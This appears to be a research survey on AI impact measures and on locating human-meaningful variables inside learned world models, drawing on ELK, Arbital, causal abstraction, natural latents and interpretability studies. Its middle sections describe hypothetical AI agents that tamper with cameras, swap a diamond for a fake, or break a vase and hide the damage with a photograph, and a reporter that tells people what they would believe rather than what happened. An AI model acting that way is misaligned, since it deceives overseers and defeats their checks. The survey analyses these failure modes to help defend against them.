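For now, missed effects are probably a more pressing problem than agents that foresee everything. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot that opens a window to let out smoke but fails to anticipate that the wind will blow loose papers into a spill. If the robot computes its impact from its own forecast, its impact score will leave out the spread of the spill.

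In one study, nine vision-language models (models that process both images and text) could simulate an action before taking it. The tasks included navigating a building, controlling a robot arm and pushing boxes in a puzzle. Some agents used the simulator in fewer than 1% of cases. Agents misused about 15% of the predictions, and performance sometimes fell by up to 5% when simulation was available or compulsory. On the interactive tasks, most models outside the GPT-5 family did worse on average with the simulator than without it. Larger GPT models used it less often than smaller ones.

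The agents did badly in the interactive tasks even though the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were perfect. The experiment therefore shows that the agents used foresight poorly, but it doesn't measure errors in a learned model. Designers can avoid part of this problem by running the simulation themselves for every plan and computing the penalty outside the agent. The tested models include GPT-5 and GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced, so newer agents may use a simulator better.

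An impact measure compares two forecasts, one with the action and one without, so it can count errors in a learned model as impact. Suppose each forecast covers 100 yes/no variables and gets each one wrong 5% of the time, independently. For a harmless action, the two forecasts will disagree about 9.5 variables on average. For an action that breaks one vase, they will disagree about 10.3. Each total typically varies by about 3, so the harmless action will often get the higher score. If both forecasts made the same mistakes, the mistakes would cancel, so designers should give the two simulations the same random events wherever they can. Long forecasts are harder because small errors accumulate, as they did in Deep RLSP's backward simulation.

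Little published work directly addresses impact measures whose model changes while they are in use. Naiff and Goel found the literature lacking in 2023. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, separates systems that only predict or simulate from those that revise their own model when its predictions fail. It treats revision as a distinct capability, with open problems to solve before it works at scale. An ontology shift would happen in a system that revises its own model.

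Chu and colleagues expect such a system to validate each revision before its next deployment. Designers could then also test the impact measure, by scoring a fixed set of plans with the old and new models and checking that walking round the vase still scores lower than walking through it. In the table of careful and drastic plans, this would catch the change at the third model, before the AI acted on it. The test would be harder to apply to an agent that revises its model continuously while it works.

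## Finding human variables inside a learned model

If an impact score covers human-specified variables, such as the state of a vase, designers have to find those variables in the agent's model again each time the agent revises it. The model may be a neural network with millions of unlabelled internal values. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* explains this difficulty with an imaginary agent whose only goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond.

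### An agent that makes diamonds

An engineer could try to measure the amount of diamond in any state of the universe by counting the carbon atoms that are bonded to four other carbon atoms. This can fail in two ways. The engineer may be wrong about what the world ultimately consists of, so that "carbon atom" doesn't refer to anything basic. Or the engineer may know exactly what diamond is but not which part of the agent's model represents it. Solving the ontology identification problem means connecting the word "diamond" to the right part of the agent's model despite both obstacles.

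Arbital's article starts with AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computer program that could be producing its sensory input. If AIXI has a webcam, people know that each program's output predicts the webcam's signal, but they don't know what anything else in the program means. The best program may contain a simulation of every atom on Earth, but there is no general rule for counting the diamonds an arbitrary program represents. Rewarding AIXI for pictures of diamonds doesn't help, because it could build a machine that seizes the webcam and shows it pictures of diamonds.

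Engineers could instead restrict the agent to models that they can read. In the article's example, every hypothesis is a universe of classical atoms, and the program stores each atom as a number for its type and a list of its neighbours. Carbon is type 6, so the program can count diamond by counting the type-6 atoms with exactly four type-6 neighbours. But the real universe obeys quantum physics, which no hypothesis of this kind can represent directly. The simplest atomic explanation for a quantum experiment is a gigantic computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's webcam. The agent would try to make diamonds in the universe outside this imaginary computer, and it isn't obvious what it would do as a result.

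An impact penalty would fail in the same way. If designers penalised the agent for destroying diamonds, the penalty would cover only diamonds outside the imaginary computer, so the agent could burn a real one without being penalised.

The engineers would like the agent to decide that a carbon atom is "really" a nucleus with six protons, and then keep counting. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding but gives no formula for it. De Blanc tries something similar by mapping between old and new models, but only for very small worlds. A practical agent would use several levels of description, such as wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry. It would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamond, and so need rebinding, long before it discovered a new particle.

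Rebinding can also decide a question of value. An agent that learns about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more of them than ordinary carbon, still counts as carbon. Arbital compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person once people think of persons in terms of brain areas and abilities. A variable for "people harmed" would raise the question of who counts as a person whenever the agent's model of minds changed, and the answer would determine which harms the penalty covers. The agent could ask its programmers, but its definition of a programmer may also refer to carbon atoms, so it might have to rebind that definition before it could identify them.

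LessWrong's *ontology identification*, a copy of the same article, includes some possible solutions. Engineers could limit the agent to hypotheses about causes and effects, which are general but open to inspection. They could then define diamonds as whatever causes pictures of diamonds. They could also search for diamond by its structure, as a kind of object that contains three sets of six smaller things and bonds to four others of its own kind, and repeat this search each time the model changed. Either method may return several candidates, in which case the agent should ask people which one they meant. Neither works if the hypothesis that best fits the data is again a simulation of something else.

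### What each approach has to find

Designers who list variables need a readout for each one, which is a rule that computes the variable's value from the model's internal state. The checkers for office software don't need readouts because they read database fields whose meaning people fixed in advance. Measuring variables is harder for an AI that forecasts the effects of its plans on the whole world. A list of a billion variables needs a billion readouts, and each has to stay accurate for plans unlike anything in the training data.

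Designers can compute a learned measure's score without identifying anything in the model, but they can't tell from the score whether the measure covers the vase. Turner and colleagues could judge their agents by what happened to the green cells because the SafeLife game records those cells exactly. A real house has no such record, so to check a learned measure there, designers have to find where the model represents the vase, or break a few vases on purpose and watch the score. The second method tests only the kinds of damage that somebody has thought of.

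### A reporter that translates and one that imitates

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, ask how people could train a model to give an honest account of what it represents. Their example is the SmartVault, a building that uses sensors and actuators to protect a diamond. A predictor takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. A search procedure then picks actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some sequences swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera but still produce footage that looks perfect. The predictor can get that footage right only if its internal state somehow reflects the tampering.

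Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train it on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer and hope it also answers correctly in cases they can't judge.

To show what could go wrong, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" supposes that both the predictor and the human use a Bayes net, a set of variables with arrows that show which ones depend on which. The human's net might have one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's net might have a variable for what occupies each point in space. A *direct translator* computes the human's variable from the predictor's variables, here by finding the point that contains the diamond. A *human simulator* uses only the predicted footage and the actions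 to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

The two reporters would make very different impact measures. In an invented example, a robot loses 1 point of reward whenever the reporter's answer to "Is the vase intact?" changes from yes to no.

| Plan | Task reward | Total with direct translator | Total with human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk round the vase | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Walk through it | 10 | 9 | 9 |
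| Walk through it, then put a photograph of the vase in front of the camera | 9.8 | 8.8 | 9.8 |

With the direct translator, the robot walks around the vase. With the human simulator, it breaks the vase and hides the damage. A robot with no penalty would break the vase in plain view, so the penalty makes things worse. The wire that defines the Shanghai index in Armstrong and Levinstein's list has a similar weakness.

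Training may not separate the two reporters. Both give the same answers to questions that people can answer with certainty, so they have the same error on those questions. If the people who label the data make mistakes, the human simulator fits better because it reproduces those mistakes. Christiano and colleagues tried three ways to get better data, and for each they found a bad reporter that the data might not rule out.

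- A person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the footage. If the operator exploits one of a hundred software vulnerabilities, an observer who checks three others will miss it. But a reporter could simulate an observer who checks all hundred.
- AI assistants teach people more science, so that they can recognise more kinds of tampering. But a network may learn some facts far more cheaply than anyone could explain them to people, and a reporter that simulates the best-informed person would still miss tampering that relies on those facts.
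- People adopt whatever Bayes net predicts best. But that net may have no variable for "diamond", in which case they again have to find the diamond in an unfamiliar model.

The report's authors also tried to favour the direct translator by penalising features that only the bad reporter should have.

| Penalise a reporter if it | Why this might favour translation | How a bad reporter could still win |
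|---|---|---|
| is complex | Translation needs a few definitions, while simulation needs a whole model of human reasoning | With a large enough predictor, the definitions become more complex than the human model |
| computes a lot | Translation can reuse the predictor's work | Simulating a person may be cheap on the questions used in training |
| relies on values the predictor computes late | The footage comes last | It may be clear that nobody will notice a theft before it is clear whether the theft happens |
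| works with many predictors | Translation fits one predictor's variables, while simulation needs only the footage | The reporter can check for the predictor it trained with, and give nonsense answers for any other |

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* also considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, because a human simulator's answers should be easy to predict from the footage alone. However, a reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations that fit the footage. Its answers would then vary without containing any information about what had happened.

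The report rejects any method that fails in a single conceivable case, so these counterexamples show only that a bad reporter could win, not that ordinary training would usually produce one. It describes penalising computation as more promising than its other penalties. It also expresses great uncertainty about how much of the remaining difficulty is ontology identification, mentioning both 50% and 5%. At the end of 2021, the authors expected to make significant progress within a year, either towards a solution or towards knowing why the problem is hard. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a method that passes the report's test.

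Impact measures may need only the easiest part of finding human variables in a learned model. Christiano and colleagues restrict the problem to concrete questions with unambiguous answers, such as whether a diamond is in a room. Whether a vase is intact and what the air pressure is in Dhaka are questions of the same kind. A reporter that answered only such questions would not have to settle ambiguous ones, such as whether a chimpanzee is a person.

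### When a sum can stand for its parts

A direct translator needs a function from the model's detailed variables to the coarse ones people use. Many such functions exist, and most would be useless for predicting what an action does. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, define when a coarse causal model is a faithful summary of a detailed one. The core condition is

$$\tau\big(M_L(u, i)\big) = M_H\big(\tau_U(u),\, \omega(i)\big)$$

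$M_L(u,i)$ is the detailed state that results if someone takes action $i$ under background conditions $u$, and $\tau$ summarises that state in coarse variables. On the right, $\tau_U$ and $\omega$ translate the conditions and the action into coarse terms, and the coarse model $M_H$ then predicts the outcome. The two sides must agree for every allowed action. An impact score over the coarse variables is then the same whether designers compute it from the detailed model or the coarse one.

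For example, an AI might spread fertiliser over three fields that drain into a lake. The baseline is 100 kg on each field, and the coarse variable is the total amount of fertiliser.

| Fertiliser on the three fields (kg) | Total (kg) | Run-off if every field loses 20% (kg) | Run-off if the third field loses 50% (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100 (baseline) | 300 | 60 | 90 |
| 200, 100, 0 | 300 | 60 | 60 |
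| 0, 0, 300 | 300 | 60 | 150 |

If every field loses a fifth of its fertiliser, the run-off is always 0.2 times the total. The total is the same in every row, so the coarse measure correctly gives an impact of 0. If the third field lies next to the water and loses half, the coarse measure still gives 0, but moving all the fertiliser there raises the run-off by two thirds. No rule based on the total can fix this, because the same total leads to three different outcomes. Beckers and Halpern give the same warning about replacing $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ with their sum. One of their examples, which uses averages, shows that each detailed cause must contribute the same amount to the effects overall for such a replacement to be safe.

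A faithful summary can still omit what people care about. Suppose again that every field loses 20%, but the first two drain into a northern lake and the third into a southern one. Moving all the fertiliser to the third field triples the southern lake's run-off, from 20 to 60 kg. Total fertiliser still predicts total run-off perfectly, so the coarse model passes the test and the measured impact is still 0. Beckers and Halpern accept that which differences are inessential depends partly on who is judging.

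Whether a summary is faithful also depends on what the agent can do. In another of their examples, 99 voters belong to three groups of 33, and a campaign can show either or both of two advertisements. Members of a group respond to the advertisements in the same way, so the number of votes in each group is a good enough variable. This works only because the campaign can't target individual voters. Changing one voter's vote has no clear counterpart in a model that contains only group totals. Coarse variables that suited an AI with two advertisements might therefore fail for an AI that can write to each voter separately, even if the voters are the same.

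The theory also shows how easily people could find a false match. *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024), a survey, traces the theory back to a 2017 paper by Rubenstein and colleagues. Their definition required the two models to agree only for certain actions and for given probabilities of the background conditions. Beckers and Halpern construct two unrelated models that each count as a summary of the other under that definition, because the only allowed action is to do nothing and only one background condition ever occurs. They therefore require agreement under all background conditions and let the summary determine which actions correspond. An engineer who matches part of a network to "vase intact" on a few photographs, without changing anything in the scene, has similarly weak evidence of a match.

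### Variables that another model must contain

Causal abstraction tests a proposed translation. Wentworth and Lorell, in *Natural Latents*, ask when a translation must exist even if nobody has examined the other agent's model. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but explain them with different hidden variables. Alice's variable $\Lambda$ is a natural latent if

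$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\, P(X_2 \mid \Lambda) \quad \text{and} \quad \Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

The left equation, called mediation, means that $\Lambda$ explains everything the two observations have in common. The right equation, called redundancy, means that either observation alone reveals $\Lambda$. The temperature of a gas that has settled in a closed container nearly meets both conditions. Any sizeable portion of the gas reveals the temperature, and two separate portions have almost nothing else in common.

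The theorem assumes that Bob's hidden variable also satisfies mediation. Alice can then be sure that her variable is a function of his, whatever his is, exactly when hers is a natural latent. She needs redundancy because Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his hidden variable, either of which accounts for everything the two share. Her variable must therefore be a function of each.

A person's variable needs only to be redundant for an AI's variables to determine it, provided that the AI's variables satisfy mediation. For example, suppose a room is photographed in the morning and again in the afternoon, and nobody touches the vase in between. Each photograph shows whether the vase is intact, so that variable is redundant. Mediation requires the AI's variables to capture any information that both photographs contain, so they determine whether the vase is intact.

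The theorem also holds approximately. In the paper's worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches usually agree, and seeing one result leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. By the theorem, the coin's bias then determines Carol's result to within about 0.12 bits. Carol's result corresponds to the person's variable, and the bias to the AI's.

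This theorem is the best formal reason to expect human variables inside a learned model, but it leaves three gaps. First, it proves that a function exists without giving it. Second, agents still have to work out which words refer to which variables. Third, it doesn't cover the SmartVault's hard cases. If a fake diamond looks exactly like a real one, nobody can tell from either photograph whether the diamond is real, so redundancy fails. A chemical test would restore the guarantee only if its results were among the observations that the AI models.

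Mediation is the other weak point. Whether the vase is intact accounts for at most one bit of what the photographs share, compared with thousands for the walls and furniture. A network that compresses its input could omit that bit and still predict photographs almost perfectly. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited capacity to tend to learn natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation. This gives more reason to expect a network to represent large, stable features of the world than the state of a single vase.

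### What researchers have found in trained networks

Networks contain some categories that people recognise. *Asking without Telling* (2020) used a classifier to sort representations from two early language models, BERT and ELMo, into subclasses nobody had labelled. Some of the subclasses matched familiar categories, such as whether a name refers to a person. Others, such as a division between large and small numbers, were not among the standard labels. An impact measure over such a representation would therefore include some human variables and some that nobody had listed.

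A more common method is a probe, a simple formula that researchers fit to a network's internal values to read off a variable. Designers can use an accurate probe to measure a listed variable even if the network doesn't use that variable. Designers of a learned measure also need to know whether the network uses the variable, because their score depends on the distinctions the network makes.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test those distinctions by looking at how a trained network generalises. When the possible states are finite, they give every true state a random label, 0 or 1, train the network further on a few labelled examples, and record its predictions for new inputs. They repeat this with many random labellings and compute two scores:

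$$\text{respects state} = P(\text{same prediction} \mid \text{same state}), \qquad \text{distinguishes state} = 1 - P(\text{same prediction} \mid \text{different states})$$

Each score corresponds to one way a learned representation can make an impact measure fail. Suppose a vase's true state is either "intact" or "broken". A network that generalises differently for blue and green vases gets a low score for respecting state, and a measure built on it could penalise painting a vase. A network that treats intact and broken vases alike gets a low score for distinguishing states, and a measure built on it would not penalise breaking one. Researchers need both scores because a network that always predicts 0 respects state perfectly but distinguishes no states.

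Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted orbits accurately, even for solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples of the force on a planet at each point. Its force predictions were poor, and the formulas that best described them did not resemble Newton's law of gravity and changed with the sample of data. Networks trained on the board game Othello tended to generalise according to which moves were legal next rather than the arrangement of the pieces.

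The Othello result supports the worry that a learned representation may omit the vase because the task doesn't require it. Two boards can have different pieces but the same legal moves, just as two rooms can be equally easy to cross when only one has an intact vase. However, the experiment used small networks whose training required them to predict only legal moves. A model that has to predict many aspects of a scene would be less likely to omit details like the pieces or the vase.

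Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the orbit failure to how the network receives positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate, from −50 to 50 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, into 7,000 bins. Each bin began with its own random list of 768 numbers, so the network started with no information about which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues fitted a probe to the trained lists that explained about 86% of the variance in position. Over this range, that leaves a typical error of about 11 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, which is more than the distance to Saturn. A network that represents positions this inaccurately can hardly work out forces that depend on distance.

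In smaller experiments with simple waves, the variance that the probe failed to explain followed

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}$$

where $D$ is the amount of training data and $V$ the number of bins. Doubling the data cuts the unexplained part by a factor of about 2.2, and doubling the number of bins multiplies it by about 2.5. Longer lists of numbers per bin stopped helping at about eight. Liu and colleagues report that giving the network continuous coordinates and adding noise to its training inputs solved the problem of position. What it learned about motion then depended on how much of the past it could see. With a long record, it fitted ellipses to the whole path, as Kepler did. With only the most recent positions, it learned to represent forces, as Newton did.

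Both networks can predict how an undisturbed orbit continues, but an impact measure has to compare a world where the agent acts with one where it doesn't. A model with forces can represent a push on a planet as one more force, while a model that only extends ellipses probably has no variable that the push would change. Liu and colleagues could choose the settings that produced forces because they already knew Newton's law. For most things people care about, there is no equally exact law to check against.

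Sparse autoencoders are meant to find variables without this prior knowledge. They rewrite a network's internal state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once, in the hope that each will match one concept. *Natural Latents* cites earlier work with them as evidence that networks contain a lot of structure people can interpret. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested whether the features make it easier to detect known concepts when, for example, labels are scarce or partly wrong. Probes based on the features did better than ordinary probes on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary probes did not consistently improve results.

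This is a minor setback for a list of human-specified variables, since an ordinary probe can find them wherever people can supply labels. It matters more to designers who hope to check what a learned measure covers, because they would need to find variables that nobody thought to label. A test on labelled concepts can't show how many of these unlabelled variables a sparse autoencoder would find.
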